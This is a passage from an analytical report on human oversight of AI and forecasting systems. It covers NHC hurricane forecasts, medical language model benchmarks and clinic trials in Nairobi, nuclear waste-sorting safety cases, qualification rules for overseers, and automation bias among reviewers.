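NHC issues a hurricane watch about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds on a coast, and a warning about 36 hours before. Local officials may use its forecasts to decide whether to evacuate, and a forecast that swings back and forth is hard to act on. Forecasters therefore prefer to change a forecast gradually, and Lowry says NHC knowingly gives up some accuracy to do so.

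Suppose a forecaster moves the official track halfway towards the latest guidance every six hours. If the guidance jumps 100 miles and then jumps back, the official track moves only 50 miles before turning back. But if the shift is real, the official track is still 50 miles behind after the first forecast and 25 miles behind after the second, a delay that matters when time is short.

Software could keep a forecast steady without a person by averaging several successive runs of a model. The forecaster's advantage would be knowing when to change the forecast without waiting for more runs. For example, if an aircraft has just found the storm's centre 40 miles east of its expected position, the shift is probably real and the forecast should move at once.

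Emergency managers also need to know what the storm will do away from its centre. NHC draws a cone around the predicted track, sized so that two-thirds of recent official forecast errors would fall inside it. In the Atlantic in 2026, the cone's radius is 95 nautical miles three days ahead. The storm's centre will be outside the cone about a third of the time. A town outside the cone can still flood. Tropical Storm Chantal came ashore in South Carolina in 2025, but six people died in North Carolina.

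DeepMind's model now produces 1,000 scenarios for each storm and can forecast rainfall. Suppose 80 of those scenarios bring hurricane-force winds to a hospital that needs two days to move its patients. The manager has little time to decide whether an 8% risk justifies evacuating. A forecaster could explain whether those 80 scenarios fit the latest observations, and whether the next flight into the storm is likely to resolve the uncertainty before the manager has to decide.

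There is much less evidence that forecasters advise emergency managers well than there is about track forecasts. It comes mostly from NHC's own staff and from other meteorologists, who have reason to value the work. NHC's annual report scores positions, wind speeds and the chance that a storm will form, but not whether NHC's advice led to better evacuations. Researchers could study that by having emergency managers work through past storms, some with only the model's output and others with a forecaster's advice as well, and comparing whom they would have evacuated and when.

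## Medical language models: physicians as test writers and as a check on advice

Medical advice is harder to score than a hurricane forecast, which can be checked against where the storm came ashore. Several different answers to the same medical question may all be good. More than 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT for health questions by early 2026, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). Physicians write the tests for the language models that give this advice, and in clinics they decide whether to follow a model's advice about their own patients.

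### Writing a marking scheme

Experts write a marking scheme that gives points for each part of a good answer, instead of writing labels. The best-known test of this kind is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, each of which ends with a question for the model to answer.

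Physicians wrote a separate checklist for every conversation. TechRound gives the total as 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. Each is worth up to 10 points, or a penalty if the answer misleads the user. Suppose a parent asks what to do about a two-month-old baby with a temperature of 38.5°C. A physician might write this checklist (the example is made up):

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
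| Tells the parent to get urgent medical help | +10 |
| Lists danger signs, such as trouble breathing | +6 |
| Uses plain language | +4 |
| Suggests waiting a day to see if the fever passes | −9 |

A short, plain answer that sends the baby to hospital gets 14 of 20 points, or 0.7. A plain answer that lists the danger signs but suggests waiting gets 1 point, or 0.05. The second answer would score 0.35 if the penalty were 3 points instead of 9, so setting the points is a medical judgement.

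Another language model, GPT-4.1, marks each answer against the checklist, so developers can test a new model without asking physicians to mark its answers.

Other tests use experts differently. *Nature Medicine* published a list of them with the comment *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026). For NOHARM, specialists rated the benefit or harm of 4,249 possible actions in 100 real consultations, averaging three ratings per action. SCT-Bench tests whether a model can judge how new information should change a diagnosis or plan. It scores each answer against the spread of opinion in an expert panel, so the panel does not have to agree on one right answer.

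### How often physicians agree

OpenAI checked the marking by asking physicians to judge whether particular answers met particular criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas reanalysed 60,896 of these judgements, made by 186 physicians. Two physicians typically judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because physicians decided that the criterion was met 77% of the time. Two people who ticked 77% of the boxes at random would agree on about 65% of them (0.77² + 0.23²). In OpenAI's analysis, physicians agreed with each other 55% to 75% of the time, and GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The automatic marker is therefore roughly as good as one more physician, but a small gap between two models' scores may reflect only the markers' preferences.

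A few unusually harsh or lenient physicians did not cause the disagreement. Removing the votes of seven outliers lowered the rate by only 0.06 percentage points. The researchers also found no sign that marking within one's own specialty made a difference, but this test was weak because they had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases that physician had marked.

Missing information had a clearer effect. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Test writers could remove some disagreement by adding details such as the patient's age or medicines, although missing information explains only about 3% of the variation.

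Physicians disagreed in 26% of cases about emergency referrals. Recruiting more graders would not settle these disagreements, because someone still has to decide how much worse it is to keep a sick person at home than to send a healthy one to hospital.

### Scores since 2025

Models have improved quickly on HealthBench. According to a chart from OpenAI, GPT-4o (2024) scored 32% and o3 (2025) scored 60%.

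In 2026 OpenAI released HealthBench Professional, which covers the questions clinicians ask at work. It has 525 tasks, selected from 15,079 conversations. Physicians wrote each checklist, and other physicians reviewed it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of the examples came from doctors deliberately looking for the models' weaknesses. It reports these scores:

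| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians with unlimited time and web access | 43.7 |

OpenAI built the test and sells the product that scored highest. The method may also favour models, because answers earn marks on a checklist by covering many points. A physician who writes three sentences to a busy colleague will lose marks for completeness, even if the colleague would prefer the short reply.

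The Decoder's *ChatGPT's new health upgrade beats doctor-written answers, OpenAI says* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, beat physician-written answers in all five of OpenAI's categories. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* dates the model to May 2026.

### AI that checks the clinician

A model that answers test questions well may not help a clinician treat a patient. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of a tool called AI Consult at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who train for three years and then spend a year as supervised interns.

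AI Consult sent the clinician's notes to GPT-4o as the clinician completed each part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick meant no concerns, and a yellow bell marked advice that the clinician could choose to open. A red alert opened a window that the clinician had to acknowledge, but they could then continue without changing anything.

Penda's clinical staff decided what should trigger each alert colour and wrote worked examples into the model's instructions. Missing vital signs, such as temperature, triggered a red alert. Penda relaxed its standard for the patient's history because early versions raised too many alerts about details that its clinicians did not normally record.

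Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although its two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, then judged the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI. They scored each part of a visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error. To make the scoring more consistent, three physicians had agreed on an example of each score for the others to consult.

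| Part of the visit | Reduction in errors with AI | Visits per error avoided |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 32% | 11 |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% | 14 |

The panel read records and did not see patients, and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write fuller notes, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group did not feel better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, but the difference was not statistically significant. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis.

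The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate visits. Its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' ratings. A model may rate work generously when another model has influenced it, which is a reason to keep physicians on the panel.

### What coaching changed

During the first month, clinicians had some initial training but no follow-up. Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved, which it called the "left in red" rate. The software also ran silently for the clinicians without access, so Penda could calculate the same rate for them. The two rates were nearly the same, which meant that clinicians who saw the alerts were mostly not acting on them. Penda's reviewers found the alerts generally good.

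Penda then appointed a respected clinician at each clinic to coach colleagues, and told each clinician their left-in-red rate and how they ranked. Coaches also asked clinicians to write their notes during the visit, because an alert comes too late if the patient has already collected the wrong medicine. The left-in-red rate fell substantially, and the tool's effect on errors grew. Every clinician with access to the tool went through these changes, so some of the growth may have come from practice with the tool.

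Clinicians also seemed to learn from the alerts rather than lose skill, at least while the tool was on. The share of visits with an initial red alert fell from 45% to 35% over the study.

However, the left-in-red rate measures agreement with the AI, so ranking clinicians by it also rewards those who accept wrong alerts. Penda could justify the ranking only because its reviewers had found the alerts to be good, and the reviewers would need to keep checking samples of them, especially after the model changes.

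### The trial of patient outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics, with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The trial measured treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency care, and harm such as a missed diagnosis. Two Kenyan family physicians judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in, and a third settled disagreements.

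Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and 24 to the other.

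The trial therefore didn't show that AI Consult helps patients, but it could easily have missed a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If the tool prevented 13% of failures, in line with the earlier fall in treatment errors, the rate would drop only to 1.74%. A trial would need about 43,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that drop, and even more because the outcomes of patients who share a clinician are not independent.

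The earlier study's figures imply that its panel saw treatment errors in about half of all visits. Most such errors evidently do no measurable harm within two weeks, perhaps because many primary care patients recover anyway.

Records improved in the trial, with 74% higher odds of a better rating for the diagnosis. But clinicians could copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a better note does not prove that the clinician reasoned better.

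The trial's most useful evidence about human review comes from 1,000 red alerts, which the expert panel examined one by one:

| Panel's view of the advice | Alerts | Clinician's response | Alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or mostly safe and appropriate | 918 | Followed fully | 195 |
| Neutral | 40 | Followed partly | 573 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate to some degree | 42 | Not followed | 232 |

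Even if the clinicians had rejected all 82 alerts that the panel did not consider safe and appropriate, they would still have rejected 150 good ones. The panel considered 71.6% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified. It may have been too harsh, because it worked from records and could not know everything the clinician saw or the patient wanted. The trial added no incentives to follow the advice, so it cannot show what coaching would have achieved.

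### AI without a clinician

Unlike AI Consult, which reacts to a clinician's decisions, Microsoft's MAI-DxO works through a case by itself. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes it as software that turns a language model into a virtual panel of clinicians, which can ask questions, order tests or give a diagnosis. The panel also checks its own reasoning and the cost of its tests.

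Microsoft tests how well language models diagnose simulated patients. For *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), its researchers converted 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. A separate language model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when the physician or AI being tested asks for it.

*Science* published the latest results in October 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the journal cases. Physicians did so in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

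The physicians were generalists. 凤凰网's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, points out that specialists or whole teams normally handle cases as hard as those in the journal, and the study included neither. It adds that much of the system's improvement came from better underlying models, so the scores may keep rising without any change to Microsoft's software.

These exercises test more than a multiple-choice exam does, because the physician or AI has to choose useful questions, interpret the results and decide when to stop. But the case file contains only what a doctor has already noticed and written down, so the exercises don't test the ability to examine a patient or get a history from someone who is frightened or confused.

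The journal cases also all end in a diagnosis, so they cannot be used to measure how often the AI would wrongly diagnose a rare disease in a person with a harmless complaint. The weld test had the same gap because it included no sound welds. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, but they also test only diagnosis, not whether the patient recovered.

A study from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston used records of real emergency patients. Researchers compared diagnoses at three points between arrival and admission, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026). *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* gives the results for 76 patients on arrival. OpenAI's o1 model, which received only text, made the right diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 51 patients (67.1%), compared with 42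 (55.3%) for a physician.

There is now strong evidence that AI diagnoses better than a generalist working alone when both start from the same written facts. It is less certain whether AI would do better if it started from what the patient first says. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and physicians will independently assess the same patients.

### Physicians with and without a model

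If AI alone reasons better than physicians, a physician who uses it should improve. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* lists three randomised studies that measured how much physicians improved. The last column shows how far using AI moved physicians' scores towards the score AI achieved alone.

| Study | Task | Physicians | Physicians with AI | AI alone | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
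| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Planning care | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Listing ten possible diagnoses | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

AI helped the physicians in all three studies, but they never did better than the AI alone. The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, described earlier, found the same pattern. In the first study, the physicians gained only two of a possible 18 points. They nearly matched the AI when planning care, perhaps because it is easier to add a step to a plan than to give up a diagnosis. The first study used only six written cases and the second only five, so the difference between their results may not mean much.

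The models in these three studies, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, are several generations old. Some evidence on later models comes from HealthBench, where, according to The Decoder, doctors could improve the answers of 2024 models by editing them, but the 2025 models working alone did better than physicians. The five more recent studies in the *Nature Medicine* list compare AI with physicians but do not give a score for the two together. Researchers therefore know much more about how current models perform alone than about what a physician adds to them.

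### When a veto lowers accuracy

A physician with the final say can correct the AI's errors but can also overrule it when it is right. As the AI improves, there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. Suppose physicians wrongly overrule 5% of the AI's correct answers. The table shows what happens over 10,000 cases:

| AI accuracy | Correct answers spoiled | AI errors | Share of errors physicians must correct to break even |
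|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 350 | 3,000 | 12% |
| 83% | 415 | 1,700 | 24% |
| 90% | 450 | 1,000 | 45% |
| 95% | 475 | 500 | 95% |
| 97% | 485 | 300 | Impossible |

A veto could plausibly help a system that is 83% accurate, as MAI-DxO was on the journal cases, but it would almost certainly lower the accuracy of one that is right 95% of the time. The assumed 5% rate of wrong rejections may also be too low, since clinicians in the Kenyan trial rejected at least 150 of 918 good alerts, or 16%.

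The table assumes that the physician and the AI have the same information, which is often untrue in a clinic. Michigan Public (2026) describes how Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, heard a whoosh through the stethoscope while examining a baby. The sound was a sign of a heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed. Njeri credits AI Consult with helping to catch it, but the software could not have heard the baby's heart. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* argues that clinicians spend their days diagnosing patients from unstructured and incomplete information, and that AI will have to prove effective under those conditions.

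This is a good reason to keep a physician involved, but not to give them an unlimited veto. A physician who disagrees because of something missing from the patient's record could add it and run the model again. If the model's advice changes, the physician no longer needs to overrule it. If it doesn't, the physician and the AI disagree about the same facts, and the AI's performance on written cases suggests that the physician should at least ask a colleague before overruling the model.

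Accountability is another reason to let clinicians veto the AI's advice. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians kept full responsibility for their patients, and the national regulator of medical devices had decided that it did not have authority over AI Consult. It would be unfair to hold clinicians responsible for advice they were not allowed to reject. But a veto that is fair to clinicians does not help patients when the rejected advice was right. If a clinic wanted its staff to follow the AI in certain situations, it could take responsibility for those decisions itself.

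The best argument for the veto is that some errors are much worse than others. Suppose the AI is right in 95% of 10,000 cases, and physicians correct 100 of its 500 errors but change 475 correct answers to wrong ones. Accuracy falls from 95% to about 91%. Patients are still better off if the corrected errors would have done more than 4.75 times as much harm, on average, as the new ones. That could happen if most of the errors physicians correct are dangerous drug doses and most of the errors they introduce are unnecessary blood tests.

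High average scores do not rule out dangerous advice. In NOHARM, the models' advice had the potential for severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases, depending on the model, and a model's safety was moderately related to its scores on other tests. Newer products seem to fail less often. According to The Decoder, doctors who tried ChatGPT for Clinicians before its launch rated 99.6% of responses in 6,924 conversations as safe and accurate, leaving about 28 that they did not rate that way.

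At that rate, a physician who asks 20 questions a day would get a bad answer about once every 12 working days. Automation bias makes such rare errors easy to miss. Some will be omissions, like the requirement that Purolea's AI agent left out. A compulsory second check on a short list of dangerous decisions, such as prescribing high-risk drugs or sending home a patient with chest pain, would probably protect patients better than a quick look at every answer.

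Hospitals could test this by asking physicians to record their own decision before they see the AI's. A panel that did not know which decision came from the AI could then judge each disagreement, including how much harm the worse decision would have done.

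## Who is qualified to show that a system is safe

Before an AI system goes into use, somebody has to judge whether the people and checks around it are good enough. Nuclear operators set out this kind of judgement in a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence. Writing one for an AI system takes knowledge of the work it supports, machine learning, how people behave and how accidents happen, and few people have all four.

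### Three claims and the people who support them

The consultancy Adelard drew up a mock safety case for a trial that ONR and the Environment Agency ran in 2023. Its top claim was that the system is acceptably safe, secure and environmentally sound. Three claims sat below it, the same ones as in ONR's 2026 mock cases. They covered the system's requirements, whether it meets them initially, and whether it will meet them in the future. The mock case also needed to link these claims to the top one by showing that a system which meets its requirements is in fact safe, because otherwise a system could pass every test and still cause harm.

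Nuclear sites try to keep intermediate-level waste apart from low-level waste because it is more radioactive and needs more protective storage. Operators currently look for particular items by eye. According to the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a proposed AI system would do this instead, and a gamma detector, which measures radiation and contains no AI, would check the items the AI picks out. The UK's Nuclear Decommissioning Authority estimates that automated sorting could save more than £400 million if widely used.

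A team could divide the work on the safety case like this (a human-factors specialist studies how people work with equipment):

| Specialist | Requirements are sufficiently defined | System meets them initially | System will meet them in the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste specialist | Lists the items to find, including rare ones | Judges whether the test items resemble real waste | Warns when a different kind of waste is due |
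| AI specialist | Turns the list into a measurable target for the model | Tests the model on items it has not seen | Watches for drift and controls new versions |
| Human-factors specialist | Decides what an operator can realistically check at working speed | Tests operators with the system, including when it is wrong | Checks whether operators still look carefully after months of use |
| Safety analyst | Works out which errors cause harm and what would stop them | Checks that the evidence supports the claim | Decides which changes call for new tests |

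Mistakes in the first column are the most damaging, because good test results cannot make up for a missing requirement. ONR also warns that without complete requirements, a risk assessment has no clear reference point.

### What catches the items the AI does not pick?

ONR reports that the AI currently detects about 80% of the items. The existing manual process combines careful inspection with gamma checks and has no recorded case of waste going to the wrong place. The companies want to maintain that record while sorting faster.

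Suppose a site uses an AI to pick out the 500 intermediate-level items among 10,000 items of waste. The AI finds 400 of them and wrongly picks 190 of the 9,500 low-level items, a specificity of 98%. The gamma detector tests all 590 items the AI picked and sends the 190 back. Every item it tested is now in the right place, but the 100 intermediate-level items the AI missed are still among the low-level waste, and the detector has not tested them.

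The gamma check therefore corrects the AI's false alarms but not its misses, because an item the AI overlooks never reaches the check. As with welds, ONR relies on several independent protections, but the gamma check is not one of them for overlooked items. The waste specialist or the safety analyst has to ask what else would catch them.

Participants in the 2023 trial did not think anyone could yet put a reliability figure on an AI component. They recommended a stricter approach, which is to assume that the component has failed wherever failure would have serious consequences. Here, that could mean assuming that the sorting AI picks nothing, so the gamma detector tests nothing and all 500 items go into the low-level waste.

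The site could use the detector differently. Since it removes false alarms, the AI can afford to raise more of them:

| Arrangement (made-up figures, apart from the 80%) | Gamma tests | Intermediate-level items missed |
|---|---|---|
| AI with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity | 590 | 100 |
| Same AI with a lower threshold: 98% sensitivity, 70% specificity | 3,340 | 10 |
| Gamma test on every item | 10,000 | 0, if the detector is perfect |

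A lower threshold would still not catch a contaminated item that looks ordinary, because the AI relies on appearance. The site could also scan each full container before it leaves, but a waste specialist would need to check whether the scan can detect one radioactive item in the middle of a load, perhaps behind thick metal.

The manual record also needs checking. Zero errors among 1,000 items would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 0.3% (at 95% confidence), and the record includes only the errors that someone found. Before comparing the AI with the manual process, the team would need to know how many items the record covers and whether the gamma checks included the items that operators left behind.

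### How AMLAS builds the argument for the model

ONR's workshops drew on a method from the University of York called AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out the first version. The method has six stages, which run alongside the development of the model:

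1. **Scoping.** The team describes the system, the model's role in it, the surroundings and the hazards.
2. **Requirements.** It translates the safety requirements for the whole system into requirements for the model, and shows that the two are equivalent.
3. **Data.** It specifies what the training and test data must contain.
4. **Learning.** It justifies how it trained the model.
5. **Verification.** It tests the model on inputs that were not in the training data.
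6. **Deployment.** It shows that the model still meets the safety requirements inside the working system.

The first two stages support the claim that the requirements are sufficiently defined, and the next three support the claim that the system meets them initially. Deployment is relevant to both this initial claim and the future one. Teams often have to go back to earlier stages. For example, if testing shows that the model misses rusty items, they may need to rewrite a requirement and collect more images.

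Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, explain why scoping comes first. A self-driving car might correctly read a road sign that applies only to vehicles leaving the motorway, and then stop abruptly on the main carriageway. The car would be unsafe even though its model recognised the sign, so accuracy alone cannot establish safety.

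The target set for the model at the requirements stage depends heavily on the rest of the system. Suppose the site can tolerate one intermediate-level item in 1,000 ending up in the wrong place, and a container scan catches 95% of the items the AI misses. The AI can then miss 2% of intermediate-level items, because 5% of 2% is one in 1,000, so it needs a sensitivity of 98%. If its sensitivity were 80%, the scan would have to catch 99.5% of the missed items. An AI specialist can do this arithmetic, but the tolerable error rate and the scan's 95% detection rate have to come from people who know the waste and the scanner. In a more recent York paper, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues count specifying traceable safety requirements among the most significant challenges in this field.

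AMLAS also supplies templates for the written argument, with blanks for the details of each system. The templates save effort and spread good practice, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument in the wrong setting can be dangerous. For example, "An independent detector verifies the result" might be sound at a site that scans everything but misleading at one that scans only what the AI has picked.

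AMLAS covers the model rather than the whole system, and it mainly addresses supervised learning, not large language models. York has separate guidance for the whole system, called SACE. According to Lloyd's Register Foundation's *AAIP launch new guidance on the safety of autonomous systems*, SACE has eight stages and sits above AMLAS. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* adapts AMLAS for makers of health products. AMLAS starts from the system requirements, so even a developer who follows it carefully depends on them. If nobody has asked about the items left behind, the model can meet its requirements while the site sends waste to the wrong place.

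### Three ways to decide who is qualified

UK nuclear sites need "suitably qualified and experienced persons", and people are qualified for a particular task. British nuclear law mostly sets goals and lets each operator decide how to meet them, so the operator has to judge who is qualified for each task.

Showing that a system is safe is harder when the operator buys its AI from a contractor. ONR expects the operator to be an "intelligent customer", meaning that it understands the product well enough to judge whether the product is adequate and how it can fail. An intelligent customer buying the sorting system would ask which items the model missed and whether any of the test items came from its own site. The supplier may be reluctant to answer if the data is a trade secret. ONR acknowledges that the nuclear sector currently has limited access to the necessary skills.

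ONR also wants safety cases to cover how reliance on AI will affect staff skills over the long term, especially where people make the final decision or have to take over when the AI is unavailable. The colonoscopy studies differ on how much skill specialists lose, so it would be better to measure staff skills regularly than to assume an answer. At the waste site, this could mean timing and scoring operators on a day of sorting by hand.

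In the English NHS, the clinical safety officers who review the risks of health software and sign it off as safe to use must currently be registered health or care professionals, such as clinicians or social workers. Two standards rely on these officers. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use their products. Both date from 2009, and the current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

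NHS England is reviewing both standards. It held 11 focus groups in 2025. All of them supported keeping mandatory requirements but identified gaps, including the governance of AI. The groups were also concerned that safety officers' skills and support vary between organisations. A public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. NHS England asked whether experienced people without professional registration should be able to become safety officers, and whether the minimum requirements should include a formal qualification in risk management or training in healthcare technology.

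Health bodies must "have regard to" the current standards, but changes to the law in 2025 and 2026 allow future versions to require compliance, including from IT suppliers.

Registration is easy to check but doesn't guarantee relevant knowledge. Safehand, a clinical safety consultancy, notes in its *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 1* (2025) that the standard does not specify whether the registration must be British. Safehand doubts that a safety officer who has never worked in the NHS could realistically preside over an NHS safety assessment. Requiring British registration would not fully solve this, since a registered dentist may know little about sepsis wards.

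The EU's AI Act lists the qualities that people overseeing an AI system need, rather than naming a profession. Article 14, on human oversight, is mainly for the provider that builds the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted from the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

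An EU amending law of July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed these duties. A summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The amendment kept the wording on competence.

| | UK nuclear | English NHS | EU AI Act |
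|---|---|---|---|
| Who must qualify | Anyone with a safety task | The clinical safety officer | The people who oversee the system in use |
| What they need | Training and experience that fit the task | Registration as a health or care professional | Competence, training, authority and support |
| Who decides | The operator | A professional body, then the employer | The organisation using the system |
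| Main weakness | An operator new to AI may misjudge competence | Registration does not show knowledge of AI | "Necessary" competence is open to interpretation |

The three rules cover different jobs. The clinical safety officer vouches for a system's safety, whereas the AI Act's overseer monitors a system already in use. Someone could be good at spotting wrong answers without knowing how to judge a test set.

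The AI Act is the most explicit about authority, but companies can easily satisfy it on paper. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss before 2 Aug*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies tend to offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. The EU's draft rule for drug manufacturing has a similar gap because it requires only adequate qualifications.

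A sensible rule would tie qualification to a specific task, as the nuclear industry does, and require that the person have the necessary authority, as the AI Act does. It would also include a practical test. Weld inspectors sometimes have to find hidden flaws in a blind trial. Similarly, a candidate for signing off safety cases could be given a case and asked to find a gap that the examiners already know about.

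### Having to justify an override

An overseer with the authority to overrule an AI system may still hesitate to do so. Participants in the 2023 nuclear trial wanted operators to start with "a spirit of distrust" and challenge the AI where appropriate. But they concluded that an operator may eventually need to justify overruling it, and called this difficult because people tend to trust technology.

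Suppose an operator at the waste site doubts the AI's decision on 20 items in a shift, and each override needs a ten-minute report. Overriding all 20 would take 200 minutes, while agreeing with the AI takes no time. Overriding also carries more risk of blame, because a mistaken override leaves a report with the operator's name on it, whereas an operator who accepts a wrong answer can say that they followed the system. An operator who thinks there is a 30% chance that the AI has missed an intermediate-level item might therefore let it pass, even though the site would much rather test it.

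Even a little extra work can have this effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when correcting it took more effort. The task was not safety-critical, so trained operators might behave differently, but they would also face far more paperwork.

Reasons for overrides are still worth having. They can show developers where a system fails, and some overrides are mistakes, as when clinicians in the Kenyan trial rejected at least 150 pieces of good advice. How much a site should discourage them depends on how good the AI is. Two experiments with medical specialists who gave an answer alone and another with AI had very different results:

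| Study | Assessments with AI | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) | 560 | 29 | 38 |
| *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) | 5,264 | 477 | 32 |

In the first study, specialists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, and moving an estimate across a 25% threshold on the AI's advice did slightly more harm than good. In the second, on lung disease, AI corrected about 15 answers for each one it made wrong. A rule that makes it hard to override the AI would have been harmful in the first setting and might have helped in the second.

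The risk of an override also depends on its direction. An operator who sends an extra item to the gamma detector wastes a test at worst, but one who takes an item off the detector's list may put radioactive waste in the wrong place. The site could allow the first kind of override at the press of a button and require a written reason only for the second. It could also ask for reasons for a random sample of decisions where the operator agreed with the AI, so that agreement is not always the easier choice.

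### When experts use AI to write or review safety documents

The people who prepare and assess safety cases have begun to use AI themselves, which exposes them to the same automation bias as the operators they assess. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026) examines how this could affect nuclear regulation, where reviewers may spend months on thousands of pages. An AI tool could summarise the documents, check them against the rules and flag anomalies.

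Stein distinguishes between the error of accepting a wrong finding and that of overlooking a problem because the AI did not flag it. Studies of clinical software found that clinicians changed a right answer to a wrong one in between 6% and 11% of consultations. In a study of hospital diagnosis, accurate AI raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, but deliberately biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Explanations of the AI's reasoning did not significantly reduce this drop in accuracy.

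People who intend to review automated output critically may still fail to do so. Stein describes pilots who had said they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator. A regulator therefore can't establish whether its staff review AI output critically just by asking them.

Most of this evidence comes from medicine and aviation, where people decide in seconds or minutes. Nuclear reviewers have more time, several layers of review and a duty to write down their reasons. Stein accepts that these safeguards help but expects other problems to build up slowly. Reviewers may stop sampling the original documents once the AI has been right for a year, or assume that a colleague has checked them. This warning is based on reasoning because few nuclear regulators use such tools on a large scale, so direct evidence is scarce.

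Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, gives a more formal account of how an AI draft can narrow an engineer's thinking. The engineer looks for hazards of the kind already on the list, spends most of the time checking the list, and doubts any finding that the AI did not make. Managers may then shorten the schedule because the draft took only minutes. Siddique compares four ways of working, assuming that an analyst alone finds 85% of hazards and an AI alone finds 65%:

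| Way of working | Hazards found |
|---|---|
| AI writes the first draft and the analyst reviews it | 68% |
| Analyst does the analysis and AI handles formatting and cross-references | 84% |
| Three analysts and an AI work separately, then combine their lists | 88% |
| Analyst writes a list first, then AI looks for gaps | 90% |

These figures illustrate a theory, using inputs that Siddique chose and nobody has measured in safety work. The comparison also favours separate working because that arrangement has three analysts. The low figure for an AI first draft depends on the severe assumption that the reviewing analyst finds only about 9% of the hazards the AI missed, compared with 85% when working alone. With the same starting figures, an AI draft would match the analyst alone if the reviewer found 57% of what the AI missed. If the AI found 80% of hazards by itself, the reviewer would need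 to find only a quarter of the rest to do the same.

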